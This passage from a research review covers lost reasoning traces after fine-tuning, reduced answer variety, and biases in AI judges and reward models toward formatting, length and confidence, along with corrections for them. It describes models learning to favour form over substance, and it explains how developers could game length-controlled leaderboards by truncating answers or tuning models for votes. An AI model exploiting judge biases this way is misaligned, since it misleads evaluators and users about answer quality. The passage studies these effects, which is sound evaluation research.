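| | Teacher traces | 10.9 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 21.9 |

Masking worked best for Qwen and Nemotron, which kept most of their chemistry traces and nearly all their GSM8K traces, but their chemistry accuracy ended 7 to 11 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. For Llama-R1, masking preserved no more chemistry traces than leaving the empty block unmasked, so the penalty on the block can't have suppressed its reasoning. Llama-R1's GSM8K accuracy also stayed well below the original 85.9%, even though every response had a valid trace.

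Neither method worked for Olmo, and teacher traces did the most damage. They cut its GSM8K accuracy from 96.5% to 21.1%, mostly because the model stopped partway through its reasoning, long before the token limit. The teacher's traces all had closing markers, so the model wasn't copying unfinished examples. Twist and colleagues suspect an interaction with Olmo's earlier reinforcement learning but didn't test this. Because the teacher had seen the answers, its traces also resembled the answer-first traces that lowered maths accuracy in the experiments by Lee, Lee and colleagues, but this can't be the whole explanation, since the same traces didn't lower Qwen's GSM8K score.

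Feng and colleagues restored reasoning after training by mixing the fine-tuned model's weights with the original ones:

$$\theta_\alpha = \theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{original}}).$$

They chose the largest $\alpha$ at which the model still began a trace on every question in a small calibration set. In all eight combinations of model and task, the merged model wrote traces in at least 98% of responses and scored higher on the task than the original model. How it compared with the fine-tuned model varied. OpenThinker's merged version scored 60.7% on Rust, against 57.3% for its fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning raised a distilled Qwen model's score from 30.6% to 50.1%, but its merged version scored 41.6%, losing almost half of that gain.

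### Training on the decision alone

A training answer can be as short as a single decision. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to follow a group conversation and decide at each point whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. Speaking is right only about 13% of the time, so they used macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the two choices.

| Qwen3-8B | Thinking off | Thinking on |
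|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.096 | 0.536 |
| Trained on the decision alone | 0.620 | 0.367 |

Before training, the model needed to think to decide well, because without a reasoning trace it chose to speak almost every time. After decision-only training, it made its best decisions without a trace, and with thinking on it did worse than the untrained model. A developer could no longer get both good decisions and a record of the reasons from the same model.

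Probes of the model's activations suggest that training moved the decision earlier. Before training, a probe could barely predict the decision from the activations at the end of the prompt, scoring 0.66 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) against 0.63 for a classifier that saw only the text. By the end of the trace, the probe scored 0.98, though it may have been detecting the conclusion the model had just written. In the trained model with thinking off, a probe scored almost 1.00 before the model had written anything.

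Mendi and Bent then fine-tuned the model on its own traces, applying the loss only to the decision. The model still wrote traces in about 99% of cases, but its decisions didn't improve. The researchers had kept only traces that led to correct decisions, so the model was training on cases it could already solve. Reinforcement learning didn't help much either. It scored each of eight attempts at a case against their average. The attempts usually all reached the same decision, which gave the model no training signal even when that decision was wrong.

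Decision-only training may not always harm the thinking mode. It seems to have improved both modes of the larger model, Qwen3-30B, which scored 0.562 with thinking on after the training, up from 0.494 before it. With thinking off, the trained model scored 0.713.

Keeping the trace doesn't guarantee that it is correct or that it produced the answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) corrupted one step in Gemma-2-9B's written reasoning and made the model continue from there. On GSM8K, it still reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 94.5% of cases, while on BIG-Bench Hard the error led to a wrong answer in 40.9%. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues trained very small models on synthetic maths problems in which a program could check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid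 traces, although the training traces were all valid.

### A narrower range of answers

Training can also narrow the range of topics a model writes about, which is separate from the loss of reasoning. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, linked this narrowing to the markers of the chat template. They gave five small assistants the same requests with the full template and as plain text. When they asked one model for 1,024 random news items, it covered sport, health, politics and other topics without the template, but wrote mostly about science with it.

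For stories and everyday questions, they turned each response into a vector $\mathbf{e}$ that represents its meaning, then averaged the distance $1 - \cos(\mathbf{e}_i, \mathbf{e}_j)$ over pairs of responses to the same prompt. For news, travel and books, they measured how evenly the responses spread over different topics or titles. The bare request gave more varied responses than the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. On one story task, Llama 3 8B's average distance was 0.38 with the bare request and 0.19 with the template.

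Replacing the markers with meaningless ones restored little of the variety, and even plain labels for the user and the assistant reduced it. Sampling more randomly increased variety less with the template than without it. Telling the model to be creative worked well for news but barely worked for stories.

Dropping the template can make answers less accurate, because the model has learned to behave as an assistant when it sees the template's markers. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model that Yun and colleagues fine-tuned with the template scored 39.4% on GSM8K with it and 23.9% without it, so some of the extra variety may be poorer answers. A version fine-tuned on bare instructions from the start scored 43.6%, and its responses were more varied than the templated model's on eight of nine tasks. The template evidently isn't necessary for good answers, but the prompt should match the format the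 model was trained on.

In the study by Karouzos and colleagues, removing the reasoning trace from Olmo 3 Think didn't restore variety, but those tests removed only the trace. The two results are compatible if the narrowing is stored in the weights and the chat markers help trigger it. The training method also matters. Versions of Olmo 3 that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's variety, compared with 38% for the Think model and 34% for the Instruct model.

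Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers, where losing it does no harm. Karouzos and colleagues measured the loss again among correct answers only. On a set of short programming tasks, 38% of the loss remained, so most of it came from eliminating mistakes. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, 83% remained.

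## Tests of whether raters and AI judges reward form

Training can change the form of a model's answers without making them better, and human raters or AI judges may not notice. In the study by Raghavendra and colleagues, GPT-4o usually preferred the chat-trained model's maths answers, although the other model solved far more of the problems. The two models' answers differed in many ways, so this result doesn't show which differences led to GPT-4o's preference. A cleaner test changes only the form of an answer and checks whether the score changes.

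In the library example, a rater would see the same sentences about the boiler twice, once as a paragraph and once as bullets. A rater who cares only about content should call it a tie, or at least choose each form about equally often. Some AI judges favour whichever answer they read first, so a careful test should show each pair in both orders.

### Markdown against plain text

Soumik (2026) ran this test on five AI judges in *Judging the Judges*. The paper appeared in April 2026, but the tests ran from April to June 2025, so newer models have since replaced most of these judges. The test set had 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown (simple markup for headings, bullets and bold type) and one in plain prose. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The bias score is the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose, so it is 0 for a judge with no preference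 and 1 for a judge that always chooses Markdown.

| Topic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All topics | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Maths and reasoning | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Coding | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| Factual questions | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Following instructions | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
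| Creative writing | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.45 |

Four of the five judges clearly preferred Markdown overall. The exception, GPT-4o, preferred plain prose for code and creative writing. Each topic score comes from only 20 verdicts, so small differences between topics mean little. The order of the answers hardly affected any judge's verdicts.

Two people, one of them Soumik, then read 30 of the pairs and said which answer they would rather read and use. They chose Markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. Llama's figure understates its preference, because it called most of the other pairs ties and chose prose only 3% of the time.

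The human figure has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points even if all 60 verdicts count as independent, and one of the two readers had designed the study. Soumik excluded a third volunteer who picked the first answer all 30 times. The gap for Gemini and Claude is too large for sampling error to explain, but two readers are too few to show what people in general prefer.

### Lists, bold text, links and emojis

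Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tested several Markdown features one at a time. They collected answers containing a given feature from seven open models, removed the feature, and had judges and reward models compare the two versions, using 200 pairs for each feature. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each judge or reward model preferred the version with the feature, counting a tie as half a win.

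| Judge or reward model | Bold | List | Link | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 87.3 | 86.8 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 99.3 | 88.8 | 75.0 | 97.3 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 98.0 | 50.5 | 27.0 | 55.0 |
| FsfairX 8B | 95.5 | 68.5 | 64.5 | 15.0 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 77.5 | 84.0 | 62.0 | 28.0 |

All five preferred bold text, but they differed on emojis, so training a model to score well with one of them could lower its score with another. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that its developers retrained to remove several other biases. The retraining weakened its preference for bold text but strengthened its preference for lists.

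The results for links are harder to interpret because deleting a link can also delete information. Bold type adds no facts, so a preference for it is clearer evidence of a preference for form.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues studied human preferences in about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers. The winning answers were longer and more often contained bold text and lists. This pattern was weaker than in GPT-4's choices, and the human voters didn't share GPT-4's preference for links and emojis. The answers being compared differed in content as well as formatting, so some of the pattern may exist because better models also use more formatting.

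### Style against factual accuracy

A preference for bold text does little harm if it only decides between equally good answers, but it matters more if it can outweigh a factual error. In 2023, Wu and Aji found that answers with factual errors sometimes received better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, measured how much different faults lower a chat model's score from an AI judge. They took the model's answers from a benchmark that scores models by how often an AI judge prefers their answers to GPT-4's. They then introduced one fault at a time into all the answers and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%. Compressing the answers as far as possible lowered it by 63%, and a sarcastic tone by 96%.

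Compression and sarcasm altered every sentence, while the error changed one fact in what was often a long answer, and the judge may not have been able to detect it. The compressed answers may also have lost useful explanation, although the instructions were to keep every factual claim. Even so, a score that falls by only 13% when every answer contains a serious mistake is a poor measure of accuracy.

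Feuer and colleagues also asked four judges to rate style, correctness and other qualities separately. Across the tested models, the overall verdict correlated at 0.999 with the style rating and at 0.88 with the correctness rating. This is weaker evidence than the altered answers, because each judge gave all the ratings, and a good overall impression could have raised every one of them.

More recent judges are better at rejecting attractive wrong answers than these results might suggest. Soumik also tested five judges on 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better but the other has some superficial appeal. With a simple prompt, the judges agreed with the human label on 66.5% (Llama) to 83.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of the pairs. Requiring step-by-step analysis before the verdict raised Claude's agreement from 74% to 87% and reduced its bias score for Markdown from 0.68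 to 0.49. Judges are language models too, so whether they give their reasons before or after the verdict can affect their accuracy, as it can when a model answers a question.

### Nine pairings from one question

Reward models have the same problem, and *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests for it. The benchmark has 1,327 questions on chat, code, maths and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. Each answer comes in three versions: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons for each question.

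| Correct answer | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed, with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A comparison is easy when the correct answer has the richer form, normal when both answers have the same form, and hard when the wrong answer has the richer form. A reward model that scored answers only on content would be equally accurate on all three kinds. One that scored them only on form would get every easy pair right, every hard pair wrong, and about 50% of the normal pairs right.

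Scores from one reward model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, show how this happens. It gave 4.48 to a sentence correctly saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" is wrong, but scored 4.47. When the wrong sentence also had a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, it scored 4.66. Being right was therefore worth 0.01 and the extra phrase 0.19. If the phrase would add as much to the correct sentence, the three kinds of comparison come out like this:

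| Comparison | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Longer, 4.67 | Shorter, 4.47 | Correct |
| Normal | Shorter, 4.48 | Shorter, 4.47 | Correct, barely |
| Hard | Shorter, 4.48 | Longer, 4.66 | Wrong |

The best overall model in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 70.1%, scoring 89.0% on easy pairs, 74.7% on normal pairs and 46.6% on hard pairs. It scored only 28.4% on hard maths pairs, so training a model on its scores could reward a well-presented wrong solution over a plain correct one.

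SOLAR-10.7B had the opposite gap, scoring 57.5% on easy pairs and 69.4% on hard ones, which suggests a preference for plainer answers.

### Biases that remain in 2026

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that efforts to remove the preference for length had sometimes overcorrected. They tested five reward models on GSM8K problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a padded correct answer (about 480). An older model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had chosen training data to discourage verbosity, picked the correct answer less often when it was padded.

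All five also penalised expressions of doubt. When a correct answer began by saying that the writer wasn't entirely sure, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. They scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated confidently than when it was hedged. Training a model on such scores rewards it for stating its conclusions flatly, whatever the evidence for them.

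*reWordBench* (2025) reports that other small rewrites that preserve meaning sometimes pushed the accuracy of leading reward models well below chance. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the drop in accuracy on one set of difficult chat questions.

### Repairing a reward model

The obvious remedy is to delete the formatted examples from the training data. When Zhang, Xiong and colleagues did this, they lost 57% of their pairs, and accuracy on difficult chat comparisons fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. They had more success splitting the reward into two parts,

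$$R = R_{\text{quality}} + R_{\text{format}},$$

and penalising any correlation between the quality part and the number of list items or bold words. The idea is that the format part absorbs the taste for markup, and developers can then discard it. The reward model's preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5% and its preference for lists from 92.5% to 53%, while accuracy on the difficult chat comparisons rose slightly to 72.8%.

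Other repairs work on a finished reward model. Fein and colleagues averaged its internal activations over padded answers and over concise ones, and took the difference as a direction $\mathbf{p}$ that represents length. They then removed that direction from each new activation $\mathbf{h}$ (with $\mathbf{p}$ scaled to length 1):

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p} \cdot \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}.$$

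This reduced the length bias in both directions, and average accuracy on a general benchmark fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same approach didn't work for the tendency to agree with the user, which seems to share its direction with signals the model needs.

Researchers can use RM-Bench to check whether a repair has removed a bias or replaced it with another. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested the length correction by Huang and colleagues alongside their own method, which fixes a small set of neurons at typical values. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, instead reweighted each training pair based on its estimated effect on the model's losses on easy, normal and hard comparisons, then retrained the model.

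| Reward model | Repair | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
| FsfairX | Length correction | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 |
| FsfairX | Fixed neurons | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Reweighted training pairs | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 |

The length correction raised accuracy on hard pairs by 30 points but lowered it on easy pairs by almost as much, because the model had switched from preferring elaborate answers to preferring plain ones. Reweighting brought the three scores closer together without reversing their order. No repair in the table improved accuracy on normal pairs, where both answers have the same form, so the repairs that worked reduced the effect of form without making the models better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

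A gain on hard pairs alone therefore doesn't show that a repair worked. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) adjusted the final layer of five reward models, choosing for each new dataset which biases to correct. Average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's hard pairs, and from 32.8% to 50.8% on a set of Chatbot Arena pairs in which style and human preference conflict. Without scores for the easy pairs, we can't rule out that some of these gains came from overcorrection, although the method limits how much accuracy it may lose on ordinary preference data.

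### When formatting helps the reader

Formatting can make an answer better, so a rater who prefers it isn't necessarily making a mistake. Numbered steps help someone typing commands one at a time, and a table makes a missing entry easy to see. The topic scores in Soumik's audit partly support this view. Most of the judges favoured Markdown much more strongly for maths, facts and code than for creative writing, whereas a judge that rewarded markup indiscriminately would presumably favour it everywhere.

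The two human readers are the main evidence on the other side. Markdown probably made little difference to them on most of the pairs, since they agreed with each other on only 53%, about the rate expected by chance. If their 57% were an average of a strong shared preference for Markdown in technical answers and for prose in stories, they would have agreed more often. However, they only stated a preference, and nobody measured how well they understood the answers.

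The hard pairs in RM-Bench avoid this difficulty, because better layout can't justify choosing a false answer over a true one. But they don't test whether layout is useful when both answers are right. Soumik's design comes closer to testing this for length. In 50 pairs, one answer was usually a padded version of the other with no new facts. In another 25, the shorter answer was made by cutting a complete answer to about 40% of its length. A judge that rewards completeness should choose the longer answer only in the second set.

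GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the complete answer at least 96% of the time and showed no preference for padding. Llama and the two Gemini models also favoured complete answers, but they favoured padding too, with bias scores between 0.24 and 0.44.

Researchers could test formatting in the same way. One version of the boiler answer could bold the lease and the running costs, and another could bold the same number of random words. A judge that gives both versions the same bonus is rewarding bold type regardless of what it emphasizes. The pairs built by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues can't show whether a judge rewards bold type itself or useful emphasis, because the original models presumably bolded mostly sensible words.

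Whether formatting helps people is a separate question, and testing it requires giving them a task. Readers could read the boiler advice in one of the two forms and then say whether the advice would change if the lease had eight years left. If those who read the bulleted version answered faster or more accurately, a preference for bullets would be justified for that task.

### From scores to the next model's habits

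When raters prefer answers with a certain form, the models trained on their ratings can learn to produce it. This happens in several steps, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

First, raters' tastes shape the preference data. Paired tests show that many AI judges would add a preference for formatting, since they choose the formatted version of the same content. For human raters, the only evidence is Soumik's two readers and the Arena votes, and neither is strong.

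Reward models then learn this preference from the data, as Zhang, Xiong and colleagues showed by adding list-biased pairs to a preference set. Most of the effect came from the first few pairs. With a fifth of the amount described earlier, or 0.14% of the data, the preference for lists already reached 71.5%. For bold text, most of the increase came later. The preference rose from 57.5% to only 66% with 0.35% biased pairs, then to 88% with 0.7%.

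Experiments also suggest that language models pick up a reward model's preference for formatting. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues used several reward models to rank answers by Llama 3 8B, then trained it on the rankings with DPO. Its use of bold text and lists increased in every case, even with the reward model trained without examples of either. The increase was larger when the model was trained in repeated rounds, with new answers written and scored in each. After one round on 20,000 prompts, it used about as much formatting as a model trained once on 60,000, and later rounds added more. They attribute this to formatting being easier to change than content as a way to raise the score.

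If biased scores cause the habit, correcting the scores should weaken it. Liu, Miao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, using the same reward model with and without their repair. The average answer grew from 274 words to 331 with the original scores and to 285 with the repaired ones. Claude Sonnet 5 rated answer quality at 4.29 out of 10 after training on the original scores and 4.53 after training on the repaired ones. For a small Llama model, the repair shortened the answers but left quality unchanged. Shinoda and colleagues got a similar result with DPO. Training Llama 3 8B on FsfairX's rankings made its answers 20% longer, while training on rankings corrected for length left them about as long as before.

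It is much less clear whether any of this affects reasoning. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared four reward models with the language models trained using them. The language models tended to do better on maths, code and safety tasks when their reward model scored higher on RM-Bench, but the correlation was moderate (0.55) and not statistically significant.

In the final step, later models would pick up the habit of heavy formatting, because a heavily formatted model's answers would become training examples and its high scores would encourage developers to copy it. This is plausible, and Fein and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour or penalise the writing styles of particular language models. But no experiment here tests the whole cycle. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues repeated the training but never changed the reward model.

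To test the full cycle, researchers could have judges rate a trained model's answers, fit a new reward model to those ratings, train another language model with it, and repeat this several times. In a parallel run, the judges would see only plain-text versions of the answers. If the cycle is self-reinforcing, formatting should keep increasing in the first run and level off in the second.

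## Statistical corrections for length and formatting

Leaderboard operators use regression to correct for judges' preferences about length and formatting. They fit the regression to thousands of verdicts, estimate how much of the preference for one answer over another is associated with length or formatting, and calculate what the result would be if the two answers were alike in those respects. They can't test for these preferences by changing only the form of an answer, because the models they compare write different answers, and the longer answer may also be better.

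### AlpacaEval at equal length

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 requests. For each request, a GPT-4 judge estimates the probability that a model's answer is better than the answer from a fixed baseline, a GPT-4 model from November 2023. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's.

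They used logistic regression, which adds up a score $s$ and converts it to a probability with $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. A score of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73% and −1 gives 27%. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and question $x$, the probability that $m$ wins is

$$\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh\big(d/\text{sd}(d)\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{question}}\Big),$$

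where $d$ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's.

The first term is the general difference in strength. In the second term, $\phi_m$ measures how strongly the judge's verdicts on this model correlate with length. The function $\tanh$ levels off, so a gap of three standard deviations has barely more effect than a gap of two. In the third term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the question, and the $\psi$ terms allow a model to do relatively better on some questions than on others. The researchers estimated $\gamma_x$ from all the models together and the remaining terms one model at a time, so adding a model doesn't change the scores already published.

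When the answers are equally long, $d$ is zero and the length term disappears. The length-controlled win rate is the average of what remains over all the questions:

$$100 \times \text{average over } x \text{ of } \sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\big).$$

A model compared with itself still scores 50%, and swapping the model and the baseline still turns 30% into 70%.

To test resistance to gaming, Dubois and colleagues asked each model to answer normally, as concisely as possible, or in as much detail as possible. The table gives win rates in per cent.

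| Model | Concise, original | Concise, controlled | Normal, original | Normal, controlled | Detailed, original | Detailed, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |

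Under the original scoring, a developer could raise Claude 2.1's score well above the June GPT-4's just by asking it for detail. With length control, the same request only brought its score level with GPT-4's. Across the models tested, the spread in win rates between the three prompts fell from 25% of the average to 10%.

The correction also changed the leaderboard. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter than the baseline's, went from 29.0% to 40.4%, and the June GPT-4 rose 20 places. A Mistral model trained on preference data gave longer answers than the baseline, and it dropped from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places.

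The rank correlation with the human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but only 38 models appeared on both leaderboards, and the improvement was not quite significant at the usual 0.05 level ($p = 0.07$). The closer match suggests that GPT-4 had favoured long answers more than people did. It doesn't show that the new score was free of length bias, because the Arena ranking at the time had no correction for length.

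A developer can exploit this method by cutting nearly all of a model's answers to a few characters and leaving intact only those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The shortened answers lose because they lack content, but the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts that the model would nearly always win at equal length. One set of GPT-4 answers altered this way scored 3.7% under the original scoring and 25.9% under the length-corrected scoring. Dubois and colleagues added a mild penalty on large values of $\phi_m$, which reduced the corrected score to 12.2%, still over three times the original.

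All these figures come from the models and the judge of early 2024. Researchers have since used the controlled win rate to check whether a training method does more than lengthen answers, as Huang and colleagues did for their reward correction. AlpacaEval is still in use. OpenTrain's index *AlpacaEval Benchmark Papers* lists 12 research papers, the latest from February 2026. But current models are so far ahead of a 2023 baseline that the win rate probably does little to distinguish the best of them.

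### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has no fixed baseline, since any model can be paired with any other. It ranks them using the Bradley-Terry formula, which developers also use to fit reward models. Each model has a strength $\beta$, and the probability that voters prefer A to B is $\sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B)$. The fitted strengths are the ones that best predict all the votes.

In August 2024, the group that ran the site added terms for style. As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains, the probability becomes

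$$\sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4\big),$$

where the $z$ terms compare the two answers' token counts and their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The regression estimates the strengths and the style coefficients $\gamma$ together, and the leaderboard then uses only the strengths.

Each $z$ starts from the difference divided by the sum. For length,

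$$z = \frac{L_A - L_B}{L_A + L_B}.$$

Dividing the difference in length by the combined length gives $20/1020$, or about 0.02, for answers of 520 and 500 tokens. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens also differ by 20, but the result is $20/60$, or about 0.33. This fits how readers see length, since 20 extra tokens double a 20-token answer but are barely noticeable in a 500-token one.

Here is an invented example that uses only the length term. Assistant A answers the library's boiler question in 600 tokens and assistant B answers in 200, so $z = 400/800 = 0.5$. Suppose the fit to many votes gives $\beta_A - \beta_B = -0.1$ and a length coefficient of 1. (The published coefficients use a rescaled $z$, so this 1 isn't comparable with them.)

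| | Strength | Length | Total score | Probability that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 59.9% |
| Adjusted | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 47.5% |

A wins three votes in five, but the adjusted figure puts B slightly ahead.

On the real data, length mattered much more than Markdown. LMSYS estimated coefficients of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. If these are per standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of votes between equally strong models, and an answer with one standard deviation more lists would win just under 51%. Human voters seem to care much less about Markdown than most of the AI judges did in paired tests.

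The table shows how some models' ranks changed. Several models could share a rank, so a jump of a few places may reflect a small change in score.

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May version) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

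On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

Controlling for Markdown alone moved Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o mini further than controlling for length alone. If length matters more, this is probably because answers with many lists also tend to be long. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because the list term picked up part of the effect of length. Adding or removing the Markdown terms hardly changed the coefficient for length. Any term in a regression like this can absorb the effect of a correlated variable that the regression omits.

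### Tone, waiting time and current practice

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emojis and tone to the Arena regression, using a Gemini model to sort answers into five tones from very negative to very positive. Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238. The coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.026 for a neutral tone and almost exactly zero for emojis. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

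The experimental Llama had already caused a dispute. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made clear that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. Correcting only for known features can't keep up with a developer who optimises directly for votes.

It is also hard to decide whether tone counts as style. Very negative answers beat neutral ones in 54% of comparisons between the two, and Chen, Chiang and colleagues suggest that this happens when users ask the chatbot to "roast" them. The harsh tone is then what the user asked for, and removing its effect would deny the model credit for following the request.

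The site, now called Arena, still uses this approach. Arena's *FAQ* describes Bradley-Terry ratings with additional features for style control, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* records changes to the regression. In August 2025, the operators noticed that style had different effects on answers based on web searches, so they made the plain Bradley-Terry ranking the default for those answers while they studied the difference. In May 2026, they began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into comparisons. Those voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, so the operators added a term to the regression for each bias.

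Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, runs a similar leaderboard inside its own chat app. The app occasionally shows users a second model's reply beside the one from the model they are already using. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes controls for token count, Markdown and loading time, plus a term for the model already in the conversation. Before correction, a reply 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%.

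Scale AI ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the wordiest models, first without controls and fourth with the length control. OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text through its API, rose from ninth to fifth with the Markdown control alone. GPT-5 Chat ranked first with all the controls.

### When better reasoning takes more words

The main weakness of all these regressions appears when length and quality have a common cause. Suppose the model affects both the reasoning in its answer and the answer's length, and each of these affects the vote. Length control is meant to remove the effect of length on the vote. If there are no other causal links between these variables, it can do so without removing the effect of reasoning.

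Now add an arrow from reasoning to length, because setting out a calculation takes words. Longer answers will then win partly because they contain more reasoning. Nobody has measured the reasoning, so the regression credits its effect to length. In symbols, suppose the true score is

$$\beta_A - \beta_B + b\,z + a\,r,$$

where $z$ is the difference in length, $b$ the voters' taste for length itself, $r$ the difference in reasoning and $a$ the value they place on it. If more length goes with more reasoning, so that $r$ is about $c\,z$, the score becomes

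$$\beta_A - \beta_B + (b + ac)\,z.$$

We can estimate only the sum $b + ac$ from the votes. Setting the length term to zero removes both parts, including the credit the longer answer received for its better reasoning.

In the boiler example, the length coefficient was 1. Suppose 0.4 of that comes from voters' preference for length itself and 0.6 comes from reasoning, because the longer answers tend to add up the costs over the lease. A fair correction would subtract only $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$ from the raw score of 0.4, so A would still win 55% of votes. The full correction put A at 47.5% and reversed the result.

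The regression can also understate the preference for length. This happens if a model writes its longest responses when it can't solve the problem, because $ac$ is then negative. The correlation between token counts and wrong answers on hard maths problems suggests that models do this.

LMSYS acknowledged the problem in 2024, noting that a chain-of-thought explanation, for example, might make an answer both longer and better. The group wanted to run randomised trials, which could separate the two effects. Showing voters the same answer with and without padding would allow a direct estimate of $b$, and a leaderboard could then subtract only that. The size of $b$ would differ between judges. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured complete answers but not padding in Soumik's tests, so for judges like these, removing the whole effect of length would mostly remove credit for quality.

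Loading time raises the same difficulty for hidden reasoning. Showdown's voters tended to prefer the reply that took longer to appear. Scale AI suggests that they associate waiting with thoroughness, but allows that something unmeasured could explain the pattern. Extra thinking may, for example, improve some answers. In the same data, Claude models with extended thinking beat the versions without it on harder prompts. Controlling for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking from joint second to seventh. That control compares models as if they had taken equally long to reply, so it also removes some of any benefit from the extra thinking.

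With all three controls, the thinking version ranked third and the ordinary version second. But most Showdown prompts are conversational. Only 12.4% are about coding and 4% are classed as reasoning, so a model has few chances to gain from thinking.

### Comparing answers of similar length

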